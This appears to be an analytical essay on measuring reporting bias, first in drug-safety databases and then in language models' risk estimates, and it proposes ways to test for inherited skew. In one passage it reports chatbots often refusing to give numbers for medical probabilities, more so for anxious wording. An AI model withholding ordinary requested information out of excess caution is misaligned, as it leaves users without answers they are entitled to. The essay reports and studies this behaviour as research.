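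For some other drugs, the same calculation gave reporting shares above 100%. A true share can't exceed 100%, so the expected rate or the usage estimate must have been too low, or many of the reports must have described events the drug didn't cause.

These databases under-report adverse reactions but still over-represent failure, because uneventful treatments are reported even less often. If people report 6% of reactions and one in a million uneventful treatments, most reactions are missing, yet a reaction is 60,000 times as likely to be reported as an uneventful treatment.

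### Do high ratios mean high risks?

Researchers can test reporting ratios against relative risks from formal studies, which follow people who took a drug and people who did not. (A relative risk of 2 means the event is twice as common among those who took it.) *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes such a comparison for 15 reactions on which European regulators had already acted. The PRRs and relative risks were significantly correlated, but on the fitted line a PRR of 9.9 corresponds to a relative risk of only about 3.5. Because the sample contained only well-established reactions, the comparison can't show how often a PRR is high for a reaction the drug doesn't cause.

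*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes the correlations found in several such comparisons as moderate to weak, and they hold only for a limited class of reactions unrelated to the patient's underlying disease. The paper accepts a reporting ratio as a guide to which problems to investigate first when no better data exist, but not as a substitute for a relative risk.

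Analysts often call their disproportionality results "risk" estimates, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out, but disproportionality is a way to screen for signals and does not measure how often harm occurs. Even with a perfectly accurate relative risk of 10, a patient would not know whether the risk had risen from one in a million to ten in a million or from 1% to 10%.

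A few good reports can also matter more than any ratio. Fusaroli and colleagues found 31 reports of sensitivity to light with the asthma drug montelukast, slightly fewer than the 37 expected. But reviewers had identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases in eight countries. In four of those cases, the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those four, it came back when the patient started again.

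### Bringing in outside data

Calculating a rate from reports requires information from outside the database, most simply the number of people who took the drug. Suppose prescription records show that 200,000 people took the drug in the invented table. The 30 reports then amount to 15 per 100,000 users, but the rate of reactions also depends on the share of reactions that people report. If that share is 6%, as in the median study above, there were about 500 reactions, and the risk is 0.25%. In the middle half of those studies, the share ranged from 2% to 18%, which would put the risk between 0.08% and 0.75%.

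The reporting share is therefore worth measuring for the drug in question. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 standard daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them. The result is less reliable the more the two groups of patients differ. Fusaroli and colleagues warn that taking the numerator and the denominator from different sources can add biases, which they say is partly why disproportionality analysis was developed.

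Capture-recapture estimates the reporting share from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking a first catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. For a drug reaction, the steps are as follows.

1. Take the regulator's list of cases, here 30.
2. Compile a second list from a separate source, such as hospital records. Suppose it has 100 cases.
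3. Match patients between the lists. Suppose 6 appear on both.
4. The regulator's list contains 6 of the 100 hospital cases, so assume that it contains 6% of all cases.
5. Divide 30 by 0.06 to get an estimated total of 500.

In general, if the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases and share *m*, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. In medicine that is doubtful, because a severe reaction is more likely both to put someone in hospital and to prompt a report. If this raised the overlap from 6 to 10, the estimate would drop from 500 to 300, and the 200 missing cases would mostly be mild. Errors in matching cases between the lists also affect the estimate, and with so few shared cases, chance alone can change it a lot. The method estimates only the number of cases, so calculating a rate still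 requires the number of users.

Reports about other events are the most doubtful part of the two-by-two table, because they are a poor guide to how many people take a drug. Ghosh and Dewanji suggest replacing them with a reference sample of the patient population. They illustrate this with Dutch reports on diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water) and heart failure. Diuretics appeared in 78 of the 305 reports of heart failure, or 26%, and in 18% of all reports. The ratio is 1.4, an IC of 0.5. A separate study of drug use put the actual share of diuretics at 14.8%. Using that figure instead of 18% raises the ratio to 1.7 and the IC to 0.79.

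They assumed for this calculation that every case of heart failure had led to a report, which is hard to believe. But their formula also works if doctors report few cases, provided that they are as likely to report a patient on diuretics as any other. A larger problem is that doctors prescribe diuretics for heart failure, so some association would appear even if the drugs were harmless. A reference sample corrects the count of users, but it can't show whether the drug or the disease came first.

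### Negative controls and empirical calibration

Researchers measure a method's bias with negative controls, which are cases known to have no effect, so any effect the method finds is an error. *Objective study validity diagnostics* gives the example of comparing two blood-pressure drugs for their effect on heart attacks. Running the same analysis on ingrowing toenails should show no difference between the drugs. If it does, the two groups of patients must differ in something other than the drugs they take.

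Researchers can detect a problem with one control and estimate its typical size with several dozen. *Evaluation of disability in patients exposed to fluoroquinolones*, a study of a group of antibiotics, used 45 controls, all conditions that the drugs were not believed to cause, in a procedure called empirical calibration.

1. Choose the controls before looking at the results, and assume that the true ratio for each is 1.
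2. Analyse each control in exactly the same way as the outcome of interest.
3. Take the logarithm of each estimated ratio. The true value is 0, so whatever remains is error.
4. Describe these errors by their average, *μ*, and their spread, *σ*, after allowing for chance. This is the empirical null distribution, the range of results that the method produces when nothing is going on.
5. Compare the estimate of interest with that distribution instead of with zero.

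*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets out the mathematics for the last step. If the new estimate on the log scale is $\hat\beta$, with standard error *s*, the calibrated one-sided p-value is

$$p=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\beta-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose a study finds that a drug doubles the odds of an event, so that $\hat\beta$ is 0.69, with a standard error of 0.2. The usual test gives a p-value of about 0.0003, which looks conclusive. But suppose the negative controls came out at 1.5 on average (*μ* = 0.41), with a spread of 0.3. The calibrated p-value is then 0.21. A method that so often finds 1.5 where the truth is 1 will fairly often find 2.

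Dividing the estimate, 2, by the average error, 1.5, also suggests a corrected estimate of about 1.3. This correction is riskier because negative controls reveal the bias only where there is no effect, and the bias may differ where there is an effect. To calibrate confidence intervals, researchers therefore add positive controls, which are cases with a known effect, as *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* explains.

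This method assumes that the case of interest has the same kind of bias as the controls. That assumption fails when the suspected risk is well known. Dozens of obscure vaccine-event pairs would not have shown how publicity affected reports of MMR and autism in 1999, because the publicity was about that specific pair. Controls for a famous risk have to include famous non-risks, which are hard to find.

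Selecting controls can also be circular. According to *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource*, researchers check candidate controls against spontaneous reports to make sure that the drug and the event do not appear together unusually often. This check makes sense for a study that uses medical records, but in a study of spontaneous reports it would remove the controls that show the bias.

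### What carries over to ordinary text

In text, as in drug reports, reporting habits that affect two subjects equally cancel out when the subjects are compared. If a newspaper pays little attention to surgery in general, its relative coverage of failures in two kinds of operation may still be informative. Publicity and masking also distort text, probably more than they distort drug reports, because newspapers are partly meant to attract attention.

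Text differs from drug-safety reports most in how it multiplies. News sites routinely reprint articles. Suppose the 30 reports in the table were news articles, and 60 websites reprinted one of them. There would be 90 mentions, and the PRR would rise from 9.9 to 28, as it did after the television programme.

A text can also mention a drug and a harm together without reporting a case. An article explaining that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism contains both terms, just as an article claiming the opposite does. The drug databases have a similar weakness, since the FDA warns that nobody has verified the information in its reports. But a drug-safety reviewer can sometimes ask for more details about the patient, while a web page often doesn't concern an identifiable patient.

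Text has one advantage over drug-safety reports, because it describes some successful operations and sometimes gives the failure rate. Researchers could also borrow negative controls from drug-safety monitoring to test a language model for errors that follow publicity.

| Assumption | Drug-safety reports | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| One record describes one case | Mostly holds | Fails: a mention may be a statistic, a warning, a denial or fiction |
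| Records are independent | Holds roughly once staff remove duplicates, but lawsuits break it | Fails: sites copy articles, and one event can produce years of follow-up |
| Records name events consistently | Holds in part, through a shared medical dictionary | Fails: writers use whatever words they like |
| Someone can check a doubtful record | Holds in part: nobody verifies reports routinely, but reviewers can examine a case | Mostly fails |
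| General under-reporting cancels in a comparison | Holds if it affects both sides alike | Carries over, with the same condition |
| Publicity affects both sides alike | Often fails | Carries over as an assumption, and fails at least as often |
| No single subject swamps the background | Fails for some events, as with statins | Carries over as an assumption, and fails after famous disasters |
| An outside denominator exists | Often, from prescription records | Depends on the subject: yes for flights, often not for failures of AI systems |

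## How training shapes a risk estimate, and which answer to measure

A language model trained on text that over-reports failures should also over-report them when it continues similar text, but it may still give an accurate figure when someone asks it for a rate. Anyone testing whether a model has inherited a distorted risk estimate therefore has to decide which output counts as the model's estimate.

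### Why good prediction means matching the text

In pretraining, the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that a share *q* of the hospital accounts continue "The operation was a" with "failure", that the rest continue with "success", and that the model gives "failure" a probability of *p*. The average penalty is

$$L(p)=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

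The average penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*. At the hospital, failures make up 34% of the accounts, and a model that predicts 34% has an average penalty of 0.64. A model that predicted the true failure rate for operations, 1%, would have an average penalty of 1.57, so training would move its prediction towards 34%.

Real training is imperfect, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why it should still remove simple errors of this kind. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence would reduce the training penalty, and training would probably make such an easy correction. In the paper's tests, models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered questions in a word or a sentence. However, the argument implies only that a model's confidence should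 agree with its training text.

### Why a question about rates can get a different answer

A model's best prediction depends on the words that come before it. Training text also contains sentences that begin "According to the national register, the share of these operations that fail is", and the best next words there are the published figure. Thousands of dramatic stories don't change that, because the words leading up to the outcome in a story are different. A patient who asks how often the operation fails is using language closer to the register's than to a story's. Some writers also point out that plane crashes get far more attention than car crashes, and a model could learn from such comments to discount the stories.

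Over-reporting of failures can still distort a model's estimate. If nobody has published a rate, or too few pages repeat it for the model to learn it, the model has to base its answer on something else, and the number of failure stories is an obvious candidate. Published rates can be skewed too, since a journalist may prefer to report one bad hospital's 8% failure rate rather than the national 1%. A frightened patient's question may also resemble the opening of a story more than a line from a register, which may lead the model to draw on stories instead of recorded rates.

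Some numbers also appear in text more often than others. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) shows GPT-4 answering 30 when asked to count 30 letters, and also when asked to count 29. The paper links this error to people writing "30" much more often than "29". GPT-4 is an old model, but the same effect could move a risk estimate towards a common number, regardless of how much the news covers the risk.

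### Words, answers and events

Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to separate three distributions that researchers often confuse. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but 75% of written accounts of its tosses report heads. A model that continues such accounts faithfully should write "heads" 75% of the time. A model asked to predict the next toss should answer "heads" every time, just as one asked to guess the outcome of the next operation should always answer "success". Only a model asked for the probability of heads should answer 60%. In practice, models tend to favour heads even when told that a coin is fair.

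Each of these outputs is correct for its own task, so Wagner and Abend consider it a category error to treat the probability of an answer as the probability of an event. They recommend asking the model to state the probability, which they call second-order prediction. Rewarding a model for accuracy encourages exaggeration when it names an outcome, but not when it reports a probability. Asking for a probability doesn't remove a skew the model has already learned, and Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. Better training could improve those probabilities, but even a perfect predictor of coin tosses would still say "heads" every time.

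The distinction affects how to read the benchmark by Plečko and colleagues. One of its methods is to ask a question such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and record how probable the model makes "yes" and "no", or how often it gives each answer when asked repeatedly. If a quarter of 16-year-olds had used marijuana, the best single answer would always be "no", so a model that knew the exact rate could still score badly. This can't fully explain the low scores, because the models also did poorly when asked for a probability.

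### What post-training can add

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence that post-training changes risk scores. They gave 17 models short descriptions of people from a 2018 US Census Bureau survey and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000, with the answers labelled A and B. The risk score was the probability the model gave to the higher income.

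Base models, which have had only pretraining, produced scores clustered around 50%, so they overstated the uncertainty. Instruction-tuned models often produced scores near 0 or 100%, even when income was hard to predict from the description. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average, and the tuned version was overconfident by 22.

A tester who measured a 1% risk in this way could get a large error from either kind of model even if the reporting were not skewed. The tester could mistake a score pulled towards 50% for alarm inherited from the text, or a score pushed to 0 for complacency.

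When Cruz and colleagues asked for a number instead, most tuned models became better calibrated. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between scores and actual frequencies fell from 24 points to 5. The stated numbers were slightly worse at ranking people by income. Asking for a number had no consistent effect on base models.

A later paper, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025), found a different error. It tested four models on 31 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and transport, and also used answer probabilities. On many tasks the models ranked cases fairly well, but their scores were consistently too high or consistently too low. This looks more like a wrong base rate, meaning a wrong estimate of how common the outcome is. The study didn't examine whether selective reporting was the cause. Performance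 also varied far more between questions about the same dataset than between datasets, so a good result on one medical risk is weak evidence that a model will estimate another well.

Asking models for a full distribution instead of a single number hasn't solved the problem. In *OpenEstimate* (2025), leading models of the time gave a best guess and a spread for each of 178 real statistics. Their estimates were often no better than one based on a handful of people sampled from the population.

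Models also tend to give the same few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, how confident they were in their answers on a scale from 0 to 100. For each model, three values made up 78% to 92% of the replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 in 68% of cases, but only 79% of the answers it rated 100 were correct. Confidence in an answer differs from an estimate of how often an event occurs, but *TRIAGE* (2026) found similar bunching in estimates of patients' risk. Seven values made up 75% of one model's estimates and 87% of another's.

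Post-training can change these habits, but it doesn't always make round numbers more common. In Ansari's *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), base models asked for a random number gave multiples of ten about as often as chance would predict, while tuned models almost never did. A tuned model might still often give 95 as a confidence level, even if it rarely gives 20 as a random number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people often use multiples of five as approximations. If a model has learned this habit, its estimate of "5%" may be only approximate.

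Rounding distorts estimates of rare events the most. If the smallest percentage above zero that a model normally gives is 1%, its estimate for an event with a rate of 0.02% will be either zero or fifty times the true rate. The news tends to over-report rare events, so rounding alone could cause a model's largest overestimates to be for heavily covered risks. A tester could easily mistake this for inherited reporting bias.

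Caution can affect whether a model gives a number at all. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what doctors mean by words such as "rare". ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 94% of its replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. Anxious wording raised the odds of getting no number more than fourfold, and a severe condition more than threefold. The researchers didn't look for the cause, but developers often train models to be careful with medical questions.

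### Six outputs to choose from

| Output | What it mainly reflects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a continuation, such as "failure" after "The operation was a" | How often writers use those words there | The tester may take a fact about text for an estimate about operations |
| Probability of an answer option | Which answer seems best | Post-training can push it towards 0 or 100% |
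| Stated number | The model's estimate of the rate | The model may round the number or refuse to give one |
| Stated number after reasoning | The estimate, plus remembered statistics and arithmetic | A slip in the arithmetic can look like a wrong estimate |
| Number given with search | The pages that the search found | It says little about what the model learned in training |
| Word such as "rare" | The estimate, plus the model's vocabulary | A wording error can look like an error about frequency |

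The best main measure of inherited skew is the number the model states without search, because it is a direct estimate of the rate and depends on what the model learned. Continuation probabilities are also useful where the developer makes them available, because they can reveal a skew that the model absorbed from stories but doesn't apply when asked for the rate.

Reasoning lets a model recall a statistic, choose the right denominator and do the division before it answers. Testers should record results with and without reasoning separately, since a model might be accurate only when it reasons. They also can't treat agreement between repeated answers as evidence of accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning after pretraining each broke the link between how often a model gave an answer and how often that answer was right.

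Giving a model figures in the prompt causes the same problem as letting it search. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated how often an AI agent succeeded at cybersecurity tasks after being given other agents' success rates, and the two leading models' estimates were well calibrated. This shows that those models can use figures well, but not what they would have estimated without them.

### When "rare" means 4%

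Words for probability add further error because people disagree about what they mean. European guidance on drug labels defines some of them exactly. A side effect is "rare" if it affects up to 1 in 1,000 people and "common" if it affects up to 1 in 10, according to Vanderbilt Health, whose researchers led the chatbot study. Jackson and colleagues compared these definitions with how the chatbots and ordinary people interpreted the words.

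| Word | European guidance | Average of four chatbots | Average of lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 10% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Common | 1–10% | 36.2% | 58.7% |

The chatbots' average for "rare" was at least 40 times what the guidance allows, but less than half the lay average. Their estimates ranged from 1.6% for Grok 2.0 to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0. People's average reading of "rare" also varied, from 7% to 21% across the studies that *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed. The researchers questioned the chatbots in March 2025, and newer ones may do better.

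Suppose a model correctly estimates that a side effect affects 0.05% of patients and, following the European guidance, calls it "rare". A tester who converts the word back into a number using the lay average of 10% would wrongly conclude that the model overestimates the risk by a factor of 200. If the tester instead asks the model what "rare" means and it replies 4.2%, the estimate would still appear 84 times too high. Conversely, a model that wrongly put the risk at 4% might call it "rare" and appear to agree with the label.

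A model can also give a wrong number because it misunderstands a word. If it reads "rare" on an accurate drug label and tells the patient "about 4%", it has overstated the risk by a factor of at least 40. It would make the same error even if nobody had ever written a news story about the drug.

Two studies from 2026 test how models translate probability words into numbers and numbers into words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic had 19 models assign numbers from 0 to 100 to eleven expressions. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but mostly gave them higher values. "Possible" averaged about 51, compared with 37 for people. The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then separately asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B missed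 by 27.7, which is worse than always answering 50.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), gave nine models a set of predicted probabilities and had them choose one of seven descriptions, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger words for higher probabilities, but most of the others did much worse. Giving the models the central probability did not help, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the word rather than in working out the probability. The models did even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was, and GPT-5.4 itself scored only 0.37.

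These studies suggest opposite effects on a reader. Petridis and colleagues found that a model's "unlikely" stands for a higher probability than a person's does, so a reader would underestimate the risk the model meant to convey. But the models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested tended to choose words that overstated the probability by experts' definitions, though for GPT-5.4 the average overstatement was only about one percentage point. The studies used different models and standards, and no single correction factor would turn words back into reliable estimates. Neither study covers the rates that matter for most serious harms, since one accepted only whole percentages and the other's lowest central probability was 5%.

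### A recommended way to ask

Testers should ask for a number and specify what it measures. For example, they could ask, "In the United States in 2023, how many people died by homicide per 100,000 residents?"

1. **Match the question to the reference figure.** State the event, denominator, place and year. Cruz and colleagues named the population and year in their prompts because one score can't be calibrated to several different populations at once. A model asked only how common murder is might give a good answer for the wrong country.

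2. **Ask for a count out of a large number.** A denominator of 100,000 or a million gives rare events room above zero, and the tester should allow decimals. Dai and Wang got more informative confidence reports from a scale of 0 to 20 than from 0 to 100, but neither scale has a whole number for a risk of 1 in 10,000.

3. **Remove outside help.** Turn off search, and leave related statistics and alarming details out of the prompt.

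4. **Use several wordings.** Ask for the number per 100,000, for "one in how many", and for the number of people to whom the event did not happen. The answers should agree. If a model says that an operation kills 1,000 patients in 100,000 and that 99,900 survive, its two death rates differ by a factor of ten.

5. **Repeat each wording in new conversations.** Five wordings with ten runs each are better than fifty runs of one wording, because repetition can't reveal an error that the wording itself causes. Asking for several estimates in one reply is no substitute. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this shortcut on models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found no reliable gain in accuracy. Estimates in the same reply influence each other, and in one experiment, asking for a weight with each estimate raised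 the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

6. **Report the median and the spread.** If five runs give 5, 10, 10, 20 and 1,000 deaths per 100,000, the mean is 209 and the median is 10. The median is a better summary of what the model usually says, but the outlier belongs in the results too, because some user will receive it.

7. **Count refusals.** If a model withholds numbers mainly for frightening risks, dropping those replies removes the cases where a distortion seems most likely. Jackson and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the instructions required a number. That fills the gaps, but with answers that many patients asking in their own words would never have seen.

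## Designing a test of whether a model's errors follow coverage

Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to each of 200 events. Half of them get heavy news coverage, and 5% of those happen. The other half get little, and 15% of those happen. The model's estimates imply 20 events, and 20 occurred, so a calibration check that pools all 200 gives it a perfect score. But its estimates are twice as high as they should be for the heavily covered events and a third too low for the others.

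Common scoring rules also barely penalize errors about rare events. The Brier score averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome. Estimating a 0.01% risk at 1% is a hundredfold overestimate, but it worsens the expected score by only about 0.0001. That is about a hundredth of the 0.01 penalty for estimating a 50% risk at 60%.

A test of whether a model has inherited skewed risk estimates has to compare risks that get different amounts of coverage. It also has to measure errors as ratios, so that an estimate ten times too high counts equally for rare and common events. Psychologists developed most of this test in the 1970s to find out whether newspapers distort people's beliefs about causes of death.

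### Two kinds of error about causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) showed 106 pairs of causes of death, drawn from a list of 41, to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters. For each pair, participants chose the cause more likely to kill a random American in the next year and estimated how many times more likely it was.

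Some of the answers were badly wrong. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but 80% of the students chose accidents as the more common cause of death, and on average the students thought accidents were 25 times as common.

The researchers separated two kinds of error, which they called primary and secondary bias. Primary bias was a general flattening of the estimated ratios. When the true ratio between two causes of death rose tenfold, the students' estimate rose only about 3.7-fold and the League members' about fivefold. Secondary bias was the error that remained for a particular pair after allowing for the flattening. Stroke, for instance, killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism. Flattening alone would have reduced the students' estimate about 100-fold, to about 1,000, but they said 106. Something specific to stroke or botulism reduced it another ninefold.

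These specific errors correlated at 0.90 between the students and the League members, which suggests that both groups had learned from similarly skewed sources.

In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 74 people to estimate the annual deaths from each cause directly. They told some participants that cars killed 50,000 people a year, and the others that electrocution killed 1,000. Those who heard the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, but the two groups' specific errors correlated at 0.91. On a log scale, the average estimates correlated at about 0.9 with the true figures. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the most common cause was over 800,000 times as common as the rarest, so even a person who knew only that cancer kills more people than botulism would do well. Participants thought homicide was almost as common as stroke, although stroke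 killed 11 times as many people.

### Comparing the errors with newspapers

To look for a source of these errors, the researchers went through the local newspaper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, for every other month of 1975. In 184 days it reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. The number of deaths it reported from each cause correlated only 0.33 with the true number, but almost 0.6 with people's specific errors.

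Combs and Slovic extended the count in 1979 to a newspaper on the opposite coast, the New Bedford *Standard-Times*. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises the results. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. The two newspapers' coverage was also very similar, with a correlation of 0.97 between the numbers of deaths they reported. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) adds that later work found an even stronger skew in television and radio.

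Among causes with the same true frequency, Combs and Slovic found a correlation of 0.89 between the Eugene paper's coverage and people's estimates, and 0.85 for New Bedford. These figures depend heavily on one entry, "all accidents", because the calculation used raw counts and that entry had more than twice as many reported deaths as any other cause. Without it, the Eugene correlation drops to about 0.58, so the figures are weaker evidence that people copy newspapers than they appear. Taking logarithms of the counts keeps one very large category from dominating the result.

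Slovic and colleagues also warn that newspapers may print what their readers already worry about. This is less of a problem for a language model, because most of its training text existed before the model did. But a third factor, such as how frightening a risk is, could still affect both the coverage and the model's answers.

Explaining the bias to people did not help them correct it. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed participants 19 misjudged pairs with the earlier answers and asked them to do better. Some participants also read an explanation of how publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments. On average, 54% of the answers from those who read it were improvements, compared with 52% from those who did not.

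### The regression

The same approach works for a language model, with each risk as one data point:

$$\log(\text{estimate})=a+b\,\log(\text{coverage})+g\,\log(\text{true rate})$$

The coefficient *b* measures how estimates change with coverage among risks that are equally common. A tenfold rise in coverage multiplies the estimate by 10 to the power *b*. The coefficient *g* measures how estimates change with the true rate among risks with equal coverage. A tester has to use the best reference figure for the true rate. The constant *a* captures any bias that affects all risks equally, so a model that doubled every estimate would have a higher *a* but the same *b* and *g*.

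| What the model does | *b* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true rates | 0 | 1 |
| Copies coverage | 1 | 0 |
| Flattens its estimates but ignores coverage | 0 | Below 1 |
| Flattens its estimates and relies partly on coverage | Between 0 and 1 | Below 1 |

A negative *b* is also possible, and would mean that the model had overcorrected for heavy coverage.

The equation has to include the true rate because newspapers report some common dangers more often than rare ones. Without it, a model with accurate estimates of every rate would seem to follow coverage.

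The 1970s data can serve as an example, because Slovic and colleagues print the average estimate, newspaper counts and death toll for every cause. I excluded the causes that the Eugene paper never reported, the three overlapping totals (all accidents, all cancer and all disease) and the two causes whose death tolls the participants had been told. For the remaining seventeen, *b* is about 0.18 and *g* about 0.47. The New Bedford counts give a similar *b* of 0.20. So the participants' largest error was flattening, and a hundred times as much coverage went with estimates only about 2.3 times as high.

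### Matched pairs

A simpler version of the test compares two risks with the same true rate. The terms for *a* and *g* then cancel, leaving

$$b=\frac{\log(\text{ratio of estimates})}{\log(\text{ratio of coverage})}$$

Suppose two diseases each kill 1,000 people a year, but one gets 100 times as much coverage, and a model's estimate for it is five times as high. Then *b* is log 5 divided by log 100, or about 0.35. Accurate estimates would be equal, while estimates proportional to coverage would differ by a factor of 100.

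Homicide and accidental falls are a good pair in the old data because they killed similar numbers of Americans, 18,860 and 17,425 a year, but the Eugene paper reported 278 deaths from homicide and 15 from falls. People estimated 5,582 and 2,675 deaths a year. If we ignore the small difference in true rates, *b* is about 0.25. People underestimated both causes, so a tester who looked only for overestimates of heavily covered risks would have missed the effect.

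Fire and drowning are a bad pair for this test, even though they killed the same number of people. People thought fire killed twice as many, and the Eugene newspaper reported twice as many deaths from fire, which gives a *b* of about 1, or perfect copying. But the same newspaper reported more drowning incidents than fatal fires (44 against 33), and the New Bedford newspaper reported more drowning deaths than fire deaths. With either count, *b* falls below −2. When two risks get similar coverage, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and small changes in the count can reverse the sign of *b*. Pairs should differ in coverage by at least a factor of ten, and a tester needs many of them.

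### Choosing the risks

**The test should include risks that get little coverage.** Otherwise, a model that exaggerated all dangers would look as if it had learned from the news. If models inherit the distortion, their estimates for rarely covered risks should also be low compared with those for equally common risks that are heavily covered. Diabetes, for example, killed about 39,000 Americans a year, but the two newspapers reported one diabetes death between them, and people estimated about 1,500 deaths a year.

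**The test should include rates that the model can't have memorised.** A correct answer about homicide may show only that the model remembers the official rate, so it is weak evidence of how the model estimates risks without a famous statistic. *OpenEstimate* takes large public datasets and calculates averages for randomly chosen subgroups, such as American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. A tester could use the same method to find what share of an unusual subgroup has had a stroke. Hardly anyone will have written about that subgroup, so the relevant coverage is that of stroke in general.

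*In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) describes a check for memorised chemistry data that would also work for risk rates. The researchers counted how often models reproduced a measured value exactly, using only values with at least three significant digits because shorter ones match too easily by chance. The models did so in 0.16% to 0.33% of cases for three well-known datasets, about as rarely as for data published after their training, but nearly every time for atomic weights, which they had clearly memorised. A tester could report *b* separately for risks whose rates a model seems to have memorised.

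Memorisation can also hide inheritance. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models recall facts better when the topic is more frequent. A model may therefore recall real rates best for the risks whose dramatic stories get the most coverage.

The test should include **negative controls**, questions whose answers cannot depend on what the model learned about frequency. The tester could state each true rate in the prompt and ask the model to convert it from deaths per 100,000 people to "one in how many". Here, *b* should be zero. If the model still overstated heavily covered risks, the cause would be how it answers questions about them. Lichtenstein and colleagues used a comparable check when they asked people to compare the frequencies of English words and of occupations. Flattening was absent for words and mild for occupations, so reluctance to write large numbers could not explain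 the flattening for causes of death.

### Counting coverage in a model's own training text

Newspaper counts are only a stand-in for the text a model was trained on. For a few open models, testers can search that text directly. The best known are the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that matches a model's answers to documents in its training data. For one OLMo model, the tool covers every stage of training, about 3.2 billion documents. *The COUNT* (2026) provides counts of word sequences for all of Dolma 3, a newer training corpus.

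Researchers often use a search index called infini-gram, which can count an exact phrase in trillions of words in a fraction of a second. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out three limitations. The index misses a passage if even one quotation mark differs, so its counts are minimums. For the OLMo-2 models, it also leaves out a short final stage of pretraining. And a failed query looks the same as a count of zero, so testers should confirm that the index is working before they trust a zero.

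Most risks also have several names, so a tester counting heart attacks would need to include "myocardial infarction" and other terms, possibly over several queries. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count diagnoses, reports that one query can combine at most four alternatives and can find two terms together only within 1,000 tokens. Because many matches will be films, warnings or idioms, it is worth reading a random hundred for each risk and multiplying the count by the share that describe real cases.

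Some risks may have no mentions, and zero has no logarithm. Dropping those risks would remove the most neglected ones, which are some of the most informative. Adding one to every count is a common fix, but the tester should also try other small numbers to see whether *b* changes.

### How the test can mislead

The regression is safer than a plot of how much the model overestimates each risk against how much the text over-reports it. Both plotted quantities are divided by the true rate, so any mistake in that rate creates a false link between them. Suppose two risks each kill 100 people a year and get 50 articles each, and a model correctly estimates 100 deaths for both. The official register wrongly lists 50 deaths for the first and 200 for the second. Judged against the register, the model seems to overestimate the first risk by a factor of two and underestimate the second by the same factor,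 and the first seems to get four times as much coverage per death. A perfect model with equal coverage would therefore look like one that copies the news exactly. Flattening has a similar effect even when the register is correct.

The regression avoids this problem but is still sensitive to errors in the reference figures. When those figures are noisy, coverage can provide extra information about the real rate, so the regression can overstate its effect on the model's estimates. Suppose log coverage and the log of the real rate have the same variance and a correlation of 0.6, and that errors add a fifth to the variance of the recorded log rates. A model whose estimates matched every real rate would then get a *b* of 0.14 and a *g* of 0.76, which looks like flattening with a little inheritance. This is a serious concern because the human data produced a *b* of only 0.18. Testers should use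 causes with reliable records and see how much *b* changes when they add plausible errors to the rates.

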